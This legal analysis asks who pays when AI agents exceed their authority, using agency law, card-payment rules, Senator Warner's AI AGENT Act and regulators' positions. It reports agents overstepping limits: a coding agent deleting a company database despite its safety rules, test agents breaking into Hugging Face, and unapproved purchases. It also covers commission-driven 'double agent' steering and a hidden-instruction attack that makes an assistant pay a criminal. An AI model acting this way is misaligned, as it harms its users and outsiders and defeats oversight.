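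Courts could still borrow some of the rules by analogy. Apparent authority is the easiest to borrow because it depends on what the principal did and what the other side reasonably believed, which a court can decide without asking what the software understood. Actual authority is harder because it depends partly on the agent's reasonable understanding. A court would have to ask instead how a reasonable person would have understood the user's instructions. The warranty of authority can work only if a person or company gives it.

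Agency law also assumes that legal agents care about the consequences of breaking the rules. A receptionist who invents discounts can lose her job, and a buyer who overspends can owe damages. Software does not care about such consequences, which is one reason Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to AI agents.

*Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, illustrates the difference with a house sale. The seller tells an estate agent to hide a crack from buyers. A human agent may refuse for fear of losing their licence or being sued. An AI model without safety rules may write the false disclosure, while one with such rules may refuse, but only because a company built them in.

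Legal liability can therefore improve a model only by giving a company a reason to change it. The paper warns that companies may instead discard logs or divide a system among several firms so that blame is harder to trace. Even a company that tries hard to correct its model may fail, and the paper gives the fictional example of a literary agency that monitors and corrects its AI agent after it makes defamatory claims about rival authors.

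A hotel has a weaker argument that its AI agent exceeded its authority than that a receptionist did. The hotel can say that a receptionist who broke a rule chose to disobey, but if software offers 60% off despite a 10% cap, the cap didn't work. The hotel or its supplier could have enforced the cap in the software, while the guest could do nothing about it. The doctrine of apparent authority also answers much of the hotel's argument, because the hotel must honour a discount that looks genuine even if it broke a rule the guest didn't know about. The hotel can refuse only if the guest had good reason to doubt the offer.

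### Building the limits into software

Desai and Riedl accept that penalties do not work on software, but they think good design can achieve some of the same goals. They treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to keep an agent within its instructions and how to let a seller know who the buyer is.

Much of their argument concerns application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed formats that programs use to send each other requests. A language model by itself only produces text. To buy something, it can send a shop's API the product number, delivery address, card details and proof of the user's identity. The shop's system then requests payment approval from the card company's system. Either company can refuse a request that does not meet its conditions.

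In one example, a user named Marla asks an AI agent for the best phonograph under $500. The agent finds one for $399 and buys it after she agrees. She can also have her bank alert her to any purchase above $250. In another, she asks for references on an obscure scientific theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, a price based on a real Amazon listing, but the purchase fails because it exceeds her credit limit.

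These systems can be more reliable for sellers than a human representative's word, because the shop learns immediately whether the card works and does not have to trust a stranger's account of who is paying. Desai and Riedl also expect shops to reject AI agents whose mistakes lead to too many returns or disputed payments, which gives providers a reason to reduce errors.

But a credit limit only shows what Marla can pay, which may be far more than she wanted to spend. If the rare book had cost $2,400 and her card had a $5,000 limit, the purchase might have gone through. Instructions to ask first can also fail. Desai and Riedl cite a Washington Post reporter whose OpenAI shopping agent was supposed to seek permission before significant actions. It bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without consulting him, and he found out from a card notification.

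Riedl and Desai suggested in their 2025 paper that a bank can often reverse a purchase if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority. That now looks optimistic if, as an executive told Kiplinger, banks hold customers responsible for such purchases.

Design also does less to control an agent's promises than its payments. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an agent can negotiate and make promises before it sends anything through an API. In version A, for example, the hotel's agent could offer the airport pickup in a chat message without any payment system checking whether the hotel provides pickups. Some agents can also operate a web browser with a mouse and keyboard, so they do not need a shop's API.

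Desai and Riedl's most useful proposal for Ana is that an AI agent should explain any step the user cannot undo before taking it. Her assistant could have told her that the $500 room was non-refundable and asked whether to book it. If she had said yes, the assistant would have had actual authority to book the room, and otherwise it would not have booked it.

An assistant that asked before every step would be tiresome, so engineers would still have to decide which steps are serious enough to ask about. Desai and Riedl also caution that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision. This matters less for a warning about the booking terms, because Ana can check the terms on the hotel's page without knowing how the assistant chose the room.

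### Ana's non-refundable room

In version B, the assistant had no actual authority to book the room, because Ana asked for a refundable one and no reasonable reader would take that as permission to book a non-refundable one. The hotel therefore has to show apparent authority, which depends on what Ana herself did.

Ana's conduct probably gave the assistant apparent authority to book the room, even though she never spoke to the hotel. She chose an assistant that makes bookings, connected her card and let it use her name. The hotel saw a customer who had sent software to book a room and given it the means to pay. Travellers often accept non-refundable rates, so the $500 booking would not have looked odd.

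Ana can reply that the hotel saw only what the assistant sent, and that an agent's own claims do not create apparent authority. This argument would be strong if the assistant had only typed her name into a form, but it is weaker because she supplied the card and allowed the assistant to use it.

She could also argue that nobody at the hotel believed anything about the assistant's authority, since the booking system accepted the order automatically. A court could instead consider what the hotel reasonably assumed when it set the system to accept orders with a valid name and card. Otherwise, a business that automated its bookings could never rely on apparent authority, even when its customers had automated theirs too.

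The result could change if the hotel had reason to doubt that Ana had agreed. It would have had reason if the assistant had written, "My user needs a refundable room", and then booked the non-refundable one two minutes later. It would have had even more reason if the assistant had sent 40 bookings for the same night.

A digital credential showing what Ana had allowed could help either side. If it read "refundable rooms only", the hotel could not reasonably believe that the assistant had permission to book anything else. If it wrongly read "any room up to $500", the hotel would want to treat it as Ana's own statement. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential shown to the other side can create ostensible authority, including when it misstates what the user allowed. The answer may depend on whether Ana approved the wording or the provider's software introduced the error.

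Ana should also object quickly. If she learns from the confirmation that the room is non-refundable and then uses it, she has probably ratified the booking. Waiting weeks to see whether her plans change could also count against her.

If the hotel proves apparent authority, Ana has to honour the booking, just as she would if the booking counted as hers because she used the software. If a human assistant had ignored her instruction, she could then claim her loss from that person, but with software her only possible claim is against the company that provided it.

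## The view that the provider must answer to the agent's own user

Suppose Ana pays the $500 for the non-refundable room in version B. The hotel has its money, so only Ana, who had asked her assistant for a refundable room, has lost anything. On this view, the company that provides the assistant should compensate her.

The best-known disputes involve people dealing with someone else's AI agent, such as the passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. But many mistakes hurt only the agent's own user. In Wagman's family holiday example, every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Similarly, when a reporter's OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, the shop had no grounds for complaint.

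The provider is also in the best position to prevent these mistakes. It decides whether the assistant checks a booking against the user's instructions before paying, and it can spot the same fault across thousands of users. If one booking in 10,000 went wrong at a cost of $500, the provider could cover the losses by charging five cents more per booking.

A New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote in a June release that AI agents "must be accountable to the people they serve" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

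### Assistants that favour someone else

An assistant can follow its user's instructions and still act against the user's interests. Suppose it books Ana a refundable room for $500 when a similar one nearby costs $400, because the first hotel pays the provider a commission. Ana gets the refundable room she asked for, but she pays $100 too much and may never find out. If a human legal agent did this, Ana could sue for breach of the duty of loyalty and claim the commission. Software has no such duty, so it would have to fall on the provider.

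In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, uses the term "double agents" for assistants that work for a platform at the user's expense. For example, Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, could favour whatever earns Amazon the most when it helps someone shop there. Goodman also explains that disloyalty is hard to prove because people weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and an assistant often has to guess how much each matters to them. Ana's provider could say that the assistant chose the $500 hotel because it guessed she would like the location.

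Desai and Riedl's argument that shops will reject careless agents seems right for the assistant that bought 100 self-heating mugs, since the shop may have to take 99 of them back. It is less convincing for Ana, because she cannot return the room and the hotel has no reason to turn away an assistant that books its non-refundable rooms. An overpriced room chosen for its commission may never lead to a dispute, and users can switch to a competitor only if they notice the problem.

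### Claims against the provider today

Ana's most direct claim is for breach of contract. The provider's descriptions of its assistant may count as promises. OpenAI, for example, tells users that they define what a Dot may do on its own. If Ana's provider made a similar statement, she can argue that it promised to keep the assistant within her instructions. The provider would probably point to its warnings that AI makes mistakes. Such a warning is a good defense if the assistant recommends a bad restaurant, but a weaker one if the provider promised that users could control what the assistant bought.

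Negligence is a harder route in the United States. Many states have an economic loss rule, which generally stops a customer from suing in negligence over a purely financial loss that the contract already deals with.

Every state also has a law against deceptive business practices, and consumers can usually sue under it. Ana would have a good claim if the provider advertised that its assistant always followed users' conditions, knowing it often did not, but a much weaker one if she could show only a single unexplained error.

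Stern and Greenwood argue that the company running an assistant may be the customer's legal agent. If a court agreed, Ana could rely directly on the duties of obedience and loyalty.

The provider's terms of service may limit even a good claim to a small amount. OpenAI's US consumer terms from December 2024 capped its liability at what the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms from 2025 counted only six months of payments, with the same $100 minimum. On a $20 monthly plan, the caps would be $240 and $120, both too little to cover Ana's $500. Companies often revise their terms, so a user would need to check the version that applied on the day of the purchase.

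The two companies differed more on where a customer could sue. OpenAI required arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator, not a judge, decides the case, and barred class actions. Customers could opt out within 30 days or take a small claim to a small-claims court. Anthropic's terms sent disputes to California courts.

A ban on class actions matters because few lawyers would take a $500 case. If the same fault cost 10,000 users $500 each, a class action could be worth $5 million, but most of those users would never sue alone. The US Supreme Court upheld such a ban in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a dispute over about $30 of sales tax on a phone. Someone in Ana's position may do best in a small-claims court, where she does not need a lawyer.

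Courts refuse to enforce some contract terms. In California, a company cannot use a contract to limit its liability for deliberately harming someone. This rule might help a user whose provider secretly steered her towards certain hotels in return for payment from them, but not one whose provider made an honest mistake.

### Disputing a debit-card payment

Ana might try her bank before suing anyone. Under US law, the bank's duty to refund her depends largely on whether the payment was "unauthorized", which is defined differently for debit and credit cards. The bank may struggle to apply either definition because, as PYMNTS pointed out, it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed.

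Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit from it. This seems at first to help Ana, because her assistant had no actual authority to book a non-refundable room. The bank could argue that she benefited by getting a room, and she could answer that she did not want that one.

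The regulation makes an exception that probably defeats her claim. A payment is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her card, code or other means of access to the account. The official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. She is liable for everything they spend, unless she had already told the bank that they could no longer use the account. The usual limits on her losses, $50 or $500 depending on how fast she reports a lost or stolen card, do not apply.

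Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, but arguing that an AI agent is not one would not obviously help Ana. If the assistant is only a tool, she made the payment herself, and if the provider made it, she had given the provider her card. *Regulation and Compliance*, an online guide to agentic payments, likewise concludes that a bank owes nothing under Regulation E when an agent spends more than its user instructed. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, treated the exception as unresolved in a January 2026 white paper, so a court could still decide otherwise.

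If she had disconnected the assistant and told her bank before the assistant booked the room, the bank would have to treat the payment as unauthorised. Telling only the provider might not be enough, because the exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank.

Fraud is harder to classify. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and Ana's assistant reads them and sends the criminal $500. Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if a thief makes it with a card he tricked the consumer into handing over. But this criminal never had Ana's card and only manipulated the software that did. Ana can argue that the criminal started the payment, while the bank can argue that her own assistant did.

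### Disputing a credit-card payment

The Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. Under the Act, use of a card is unauthorised if the person using it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. The words "apparent authority" make this definition worse for Ana than the one for debit cards, because her assistant probably had apparent authority to book the room.

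Other parts of the Act help her. The card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised, which may be difficult if nobody kept a record of what Ana allowed. If the issuer cannot prove it, Ana owes at most $50. But the official commentary, like the debit rules, gives the example of a relative or co-worker who buys more than the cardholder agreed to. The cardholder has to pay until she tells the issuer to stop accepting that person's purchases. Ana therefore probably has to pay for the room whichever card she used.

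The credit rules are much more useful when the seller is at fault. A cardholder can dispute a charge for something that she or her "designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and does not have to pay the disputed amount during the investigation. Regulation E gives no general right to dispute what a seller delivered.

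In version A, where the hotel overcharged Ana, this gives her a good reason to use a credit card. In version B, the hotel is holding exactly the room the assistant booked. Ana could say that she never accepted a non-refundable room, but the issuer would probably reply that the assistant was her designee and accepted it for her. The Act also lets a cardholder raise some of her claims against a seller with the card issuer, but that does not help in version B either, because the hotel did nothing wrong.

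Card networks promise that customers will pay nothing for unauthorised purchases, which is more generous than the law requires. But the promise covers only unauthorised purchases. Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks have warned that customers who let an AI system buy things may have to pay if it misunderstands them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*.

### Mistakes and second thoughts

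Banks have reason to be wary of these disputes. Users often describe what they want imprecisely, so someone who regrets a purchase can plausibly say that the agent exceeded its authority, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). If Ana had asked only for "a nice hotel" and later found a cheaper one, it would be hard to tell whether the assistant had made a mistake or she had changed her mind. A provider that had to refund every such purchase would sometimes be paying because users had changed their minds.

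Her actual instruction raises less doubt, because a room is either refundable or not. Goodwin, a law firm, uses the same distinction when it asks whether a payment company may treat a purchase as authorised once it meets the user's most important conditions. Having users review the terms before every purchase is a safer alternative, but it makes the product less attractive. A sensible compromise would make the provider pay when its assistant breaks a condition that the user stated clearly and the assistant could have checked.

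Large merchants can already use their contracts to pass the risk of these disputes to the agent's provider, according to Goodwin. A big hotel chain could therefore let Ana cancel and have the provider pay, if its contract allowed that. A small hotel is less likely to have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

Members of the US House of Representatives asked witnesses on December 2 who should pay when an AI agent exceeds its authority. FIS, a payments technology company, told them to look to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). Banks already know how to apply those rules, but the rules contain little about providers and would probably leave the whole loss with the user in a case like Ana's.

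### The AI AGENT Act

Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would give providers duties to their users. It is also a competition bill that would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let people use AI agents from other companies. The bill's term for such an agent is a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf.

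The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains these duties:

- The agent must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must not act in a way that benefits itself at the user's expense, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflicts with "the directions or reasonable expectations of the user".
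- It must keep real-time records of what it does for the user, and hand them over on request unless the user has had them deleted.
- It must protect the user's data and use the data only for the services the user has delegated to it, with no advertising or profiling.
- It must not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission.

Ana's assistant would have breached the second duty in version B, because a non-refundable booking conflicts with her directions. The phrase "reasonable expectations" would also help users who gave vaguer instructions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs much more than they expected.

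The commission example is less certain. The draft prohibits an agent from benefiting itself, but the commission goes to the provider. A court would probably read the duty as covering the provider's profits too, because it would otherwise prohibit almost nothing. Under the sponsor's summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, providers could earn money from affiliate links as long as the agent did not put its own interests above the consumer's. A commission would therefore be lawful if the assistant would have picked the same hotel without it.

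In a US case like the Toronto keyboard sale, Meta might also argue that Muse did not meet the definition of a custodial user agent if its user had never authorised it to deal with buyers. A better reading is that an agent authorised to do some things remains covered when it does others. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the duties by showing that its agent had gone far enough beyond its instructions.

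### What users could not sign away

No contract, terms of service or consent from the user could waive or limit these duties. A court would also have to ignore any conflicting terms when deciding what the user could reasonably expect. If Ana's provider wrote in its terms that the assistant might disregard her conditions, the provider would still have a duty to follow them.

The ban covers the duties themselves, so it is unclear whether it would remove a $100 liability cap or an arbitration clause. A provider could accept that its agent had a duty to Ana and still argue that its terms limited what she could recover, or where she could bring her claim. In CompuCredit v. Greenwood (2012), which raised a similar point, the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the statute made waivers of consumers' rights void. If Congress wanted users to be able to go to court, it would be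 safer to state that in the bill.

### Who could enforce the Act

The duties apply to the agent, which cannot pay anybody. The provider has a separate duty to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply. It is responsible for an agent's violations only if they form a "pattern or practice". Ana's single booking would not be a pattern, although it might be part of one if the same fault affected many users. Otherwise, she would have to argue that the provider's safeguards were inadequate.

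The draft is not entirely consistent about whether a single violation by an agent counts against its provider. One clause tells the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to make rules for removing a provider from its register if the provider offers an agent that "has violated" the duties. On its own, this could cover a single violation. But the later clause attributes only a pattern of violations to the provider, and the sponsor's summary refers to removing providers with "repeat violations".

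Some users would have no separate provider to complain about. The draft counts people who run an agent for themselves as its provider, so someone who set up free software at home would owe the provider's duties to themselves.

A user or a large platform could file a complaint with the FTC. The draft also lets a "custodial user agent" complain. Read literally, that term means the software, but the sponsor's summary refers to the agent's provider. The hotel in version B could complain under this clause only if it ran a platform with more than 50 million US customers. Ana's mother could not complain in version A because she was not the user.

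The draft gives Ana no right to sue. The FTC could fine a provider and would count each affected user as a separate violation, but Ana could not make the agency take up her complaint. Leaving this right out was probably deliberate, since on the day Warner introduced the bill, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) also announced a bill on AI-generated sexual images that expressly lets some victims sue.

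Ana could still bring claims under state law, because the draft overrides state laws only where they conflict with it. In such a claim, her right to the agent's records might be more useful than her right to complain. The records could show whether the assistant saw the word "non-refundable" before it paid, which she may have no other way to learn.

The introduced bill appears to be close to the June draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced version describes much the same duties, enforcement by the FTC and the same ban on waiver, and mentions no private right to sue. Both versions are 25 pages long. There may still be small changes, and a few words could matter a great deal in the clause on patterns of violations.

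### Gaps in the bill

Davis Wright Tremaine mainly criticizes the bill for not allocating losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority. The bill also leaves open when an agent can bind its user. Ana could therefore show that her assistant broke a federal duty and still owe the hotel $500, with no certain way to recover the money from the provider.

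The June draft puts off part of this problem. It sets up a group of federal agencies to propose protections for businesses and the government against AI agents' actions that result from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The description of the group's task does not mention losses to the agents' users.

The bill also has agents enter a platform through a separate interface, where the platform can check their identity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it does not deal with an agent that takes over the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user.

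Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify whether an agent has stayed loyal. Even a well-meaning provider may not fully control what its agent does, and the agent's explanation may be unreliable. She adds that the bill could still work, because a legal duty can push companies to develop better ways of checking. Ana's case would need little such checking, since her instruction and the booking are enough to show the mistake. Goodman's doubts matter most in cases like that of the $500 hotel chosen for its commission.

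The bill is still far from becoming law. Warner introduced it alone on July 21, according to the record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although any senator could reintroduce it.

### Users in England and the European Union

Ana would have stronger rights against the provider in England. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms cannot exclude that duty. What the business says about the service can also become part of the contract if the consumer relied on it when deciding to buy. A provider that advertised an assistant that "always follows your rules" could have to keep that promise. The parties might dispute whether an AI assistant is a service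 or "digital content", which has its own rules in the Act. An arbitration clause would not stop Ana from suing, because English law treats such clauses as unfair to consumers when the claim is for £5,000 or less.

In July 2026 the British government asked whether its payment rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need to change for AI agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*.

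A 2019 EU directive requires digital services to match their description and do what consumers can reasonably expect. If Ana's assistant fell short, she could ask the provider to fix it, and might get part of her subscription back or end the contract. The provider's terms could not take these rights away. But these rights concern the price of the assistant, and national law would determine whether she could also recover the $500. She could not use the EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases against the hotel, because it does not apply to rooms booked for particular dates.

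The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, has published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, so Ana would normally still have to pay the hotel. Under the rules, suppliers should also give consumers control over their assistants and disclose conflicts of interest. The AI AGENT Act would be stricter about conflicts, because a provider could not favour itself at Ana's expense even if it disclosed the conflict and she agreed. The model rules are not binding unless a legislature adopts them.

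## The view that public authorities should complain for everyone

In version A, the hotel's AI agent quoted $120 a night and the hotel charged $190. Few guests would go to court over the total difference of $210, and some would never notice it. If a hotel chain's agent made the same error with 50,000 guests, the chain would take $10.5 million more than it quoted and might receive complaints from a few hundred of them. Supporters of public enforcement want a government body to bring the case because it can combine losses too small for anyone to sue over alone.

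An authority can also find out things that a guest cannot. Ana has a receipt and perhaps a transcript of one conversation, but she cannot tell how often the agent misquoted prices or when the chain first knew. A regulator can demand records that would show both before it decides whether to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

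Court orders also suit software well. If a judge orders a hotel chain to retrain 4,000 receptionists, some will still get prices wrong, but if the chain uses one booking agent everywhere, a single change can correct what every guest hears the next morning. The order would need to be specific, because nobody can guarantee what a language model will write. "Take every price from the rate table" would be more useful than "make no false statements".

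A company's terms do not stop a regulator from acting either, because an arbitration clause or a ban on class actions binds only the customers who accepted it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit making a similar point about contracts that divide liability between a business and its AI supplier, which "do not bind consumers or regulators".

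### The injury that US federal courts require

An AI agent can break a promise without anyone losing money. Suppose Ana's assistant promised to ask before booking anything, but then booked a room without asking. It was the room she would have chosen, and the assistant got the lowest price available. A US federal court might refuse to hear her complaint, because the Constitution requires people who sue in those courts to have a concrete injury.

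The leading case is TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car, and he led a class action of 8,185 people. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

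Congress had given all of them a right to sue, but the Court held that they also needed to have suffered a harm resembling one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. Justice Kavanaugh added in the majority opinion that private plaintiffs are not accountable to the public and are not responsible for making companies obey the law in general. That responsibility belongs to the government. This reasoning is close to the argument for public enforcement.

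Claims over broken contracts ought to pass a test based on tradition, because courts have for centuries heard claims over breaches that caused no loss and awarded a token sum, called nominal damages. But in Dinerstein v. Google (2023), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a breach of contract without actual harm did not entitle Matt Dinerstein to sue in federal court. He had been a patient at the University of Chicago's hospital, which gave Google anonymised patient records to help develop software for predicting medical needs. He said that this broke the hospital's promise of confidentiality, but nobody had identified him from the records.

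Other appeals courts disagree. In Carlsen v. GameStop (2016), a subscriber complained that a video-game magazine's website had shared his data with Facebook despite its privacy policy. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Missouri and six other states, held that the alleged breach was enough to let him sue, although he lost because the policy did not cover that data. Carlsen came before TransUnion, but the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, also treated a breach of contract as a sufficient injury after TransUnion, in Denning v. Bond Pharmacy (2022). Whether a federal judge would hear Ana's complaint about the unapproved booking may therefore depend on where she sues.

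In version A she has lost $210, which is a concrete injury anywhere. Her case would still be unlikely to reach federal court, because a contract claim between people from different states normally has to exceed $75,000. The injury rule matters more in class actions, because a company can often move one worth more than $5 million from state to federal court. Every member then needs a concrete injury to recover damages, so guests who received the false quote but never booked would probably get nothing.

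### Courts that ask for less

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule. Justice Thomas pointed this out in his TransUnion dissent, warning that the company's win might prove "a pyrrhic victory" if the same claims moved to state courts. In Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court had already let a mother sue a theme park that took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without the written consent state law required, and she did not have to show any further harm. Other states are stricter. Texas courts, for instance, apply a test much like the federal one.

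An individual can claim up to $12,500 in California's small-claims courts, and the British Columbia tribunal that decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* can award up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. But both mostly compensate people for losses, so Ana would gain little by bringing a claim over the unapproved booking.

In England, she could win on the broken promise alone if it was a term of her contract. The court would award nominal damages of perhaps a pound or two, and might make her pay some of the other side's costs if it thought the claim was a waste of time.

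English law is much less favourable to large groups. In Lloyd v Google (2021), Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had secretly tracked. He suggested £750 each, a total of £3 billion. The UK Supreme Court held that he could not recover compensation under the data-protection statute without proving what had happened to each person. Private litigation would be hard in either country if an AI agent broke a promise a million times without causing anyone measurable loss.

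### Who can use American consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The business does not have to intend to mislead anyone, so a false room rate can be deceptive even if nobody at the hotel knew about it.

Ana cannot sue under the Act, because federal courts have held since the 1970s that only the FTC can enforce it. The FTC may act only in the public interest. In FTC v. Klesner (1929), the Supreme Court rejected a case about two window-shade businesses with almost the same name because it was essentially a private quarrel. Overcharging 50,000 guests would not look like a private quarrel, though overcharging one might.

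Getting refunds is harder than getting an order to stop. The Supreme Court held unanimously in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to recover money. Under section 5, it generally has to win an administrative order first, then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That standard is hard to apply to a model's unintentional mistake. The FTC can seek refunds more directly if a business breaks a specific FTC rule. Since May 2025, one such rule has banned hotels from misrepresenting the amount of a charge, and it may cover version A.

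State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. Florida's Office of the Attorney General, for example, can enforce the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act in the public interest. The terms on which consumers can sue under these laws vary by state.

California's attorney general can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law without showing that anyone lost anything, but a private person must have lost money or property to sue. Voters added this condition in 2004, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from nail salons and garages on behalf of clients who had never visited them. Ana's $210 loss would meet the condition, and she could ask for the money back but not for further damages. Under New York's law, a consumer who wins gets the actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. In Massachusetts, a court can award up to three times the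 loss for a knowing violation, plus the consumer's legal fees, which might persuade a lawyer to take a small case.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has addressed AI agents more directly than the FTC. On March 9, 2026, it published the research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* and guidance for businesses. According to *UK regulator warns AI agents may exploit consumers, not protect them* (2026), the paper warned that assistants could steer people towards worse deals to benefit the companies behind them, and that consumers might rely too much on flawed systems.

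Under the CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for its AI agent's conduct just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The hotel in version A therefore could not refer the CMA to its software supplier instead. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that the CMA's new enforcement powers apply equally to conduct by AI agents and by people.

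Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to investigate a business, order it to compensate customers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. A hotel group with a worldwide turnover of £500 million could be fined up to £50 million. Consumers also have rights of their own, and can often cancel a contract within 90 days or claim a discount if a misleading statement was a significant reason for making it.

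A single mistake can breach EU law. In a 2015 case, a customer asked the Hungarian cable company UPC when the period covered by his bill ended, and it gave him the wrong date. He cancelled from that date and paid for two services at once. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading commercial practice even though it affected only one customer, the company had not meant to mislead him, and he could have found the right date himself. An AI agent's false answer about a hotel's prices looks very similar.

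The EU also relies on private organisations to act for the public. Under a directive that has applied since June 2023, every member state must let approved consumer bodies sue businesses that break certain EU consumer laws. To get an order stopping a practice, a consumer body does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the business was careless, so it can act even when individual customers have nothing to claim.

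Consumer bodies can also seek compensation or refunds for customers. Each country decides whether its residents must sign up or are included unless they object. Germany requires people to sign up, whereas Dutch law usually includes residents of the Netherlands automatically. If the hotel chain overcharged 50,000 people, a sign-up rule could leave out many of them because they would never hear about the case. The directive protects only consumers, so a hotel could not use it to complain about a guest's assistant.

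### The FTC chairman's position

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). He objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

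Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, gives a counterexample. In April, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds, despite explicit safety rules in the agent's instructions. It gained access using a password-like token it had found. Ferguson's conclusion can still hold, since people at PocketOS and its suppliers had set up that access, but his description of the facts is too simple.

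Brinsa adds that the remarks are not law and that no rule, statute or court decision backs them. Ferguson's record suggests that he would apply them more narrowly than they sound. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a provider should not be liable for offering a product that others could use to deceive unless it knew or had reason to know that they would. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its own AI could do. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025.

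Ferguson would therefore be unlikely to show leniency to a hotel that quotes false prices through its own agent. The provider of Ana's assistant would also be at risk if it had advertised that the assistant always followed her conditions. The developer of the underlying model could probably cite Rytr in its defense, unless it knew that the hotel was misusing the model.

By the end of September, the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents and the handling of consumers' data. These questions are broader than whether an agent kept a commitment to a customer.

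### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit concerns people who had no dealings with the AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

The agents had promised Hugging Face nothing, and the assurances at issue are OpenAI's own. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told users and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The suit will therefore not decide whether an agent's promise binds a company, but it could show how far a state can hold a developer responsible for what its agents do to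 outsiders.

The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from it.

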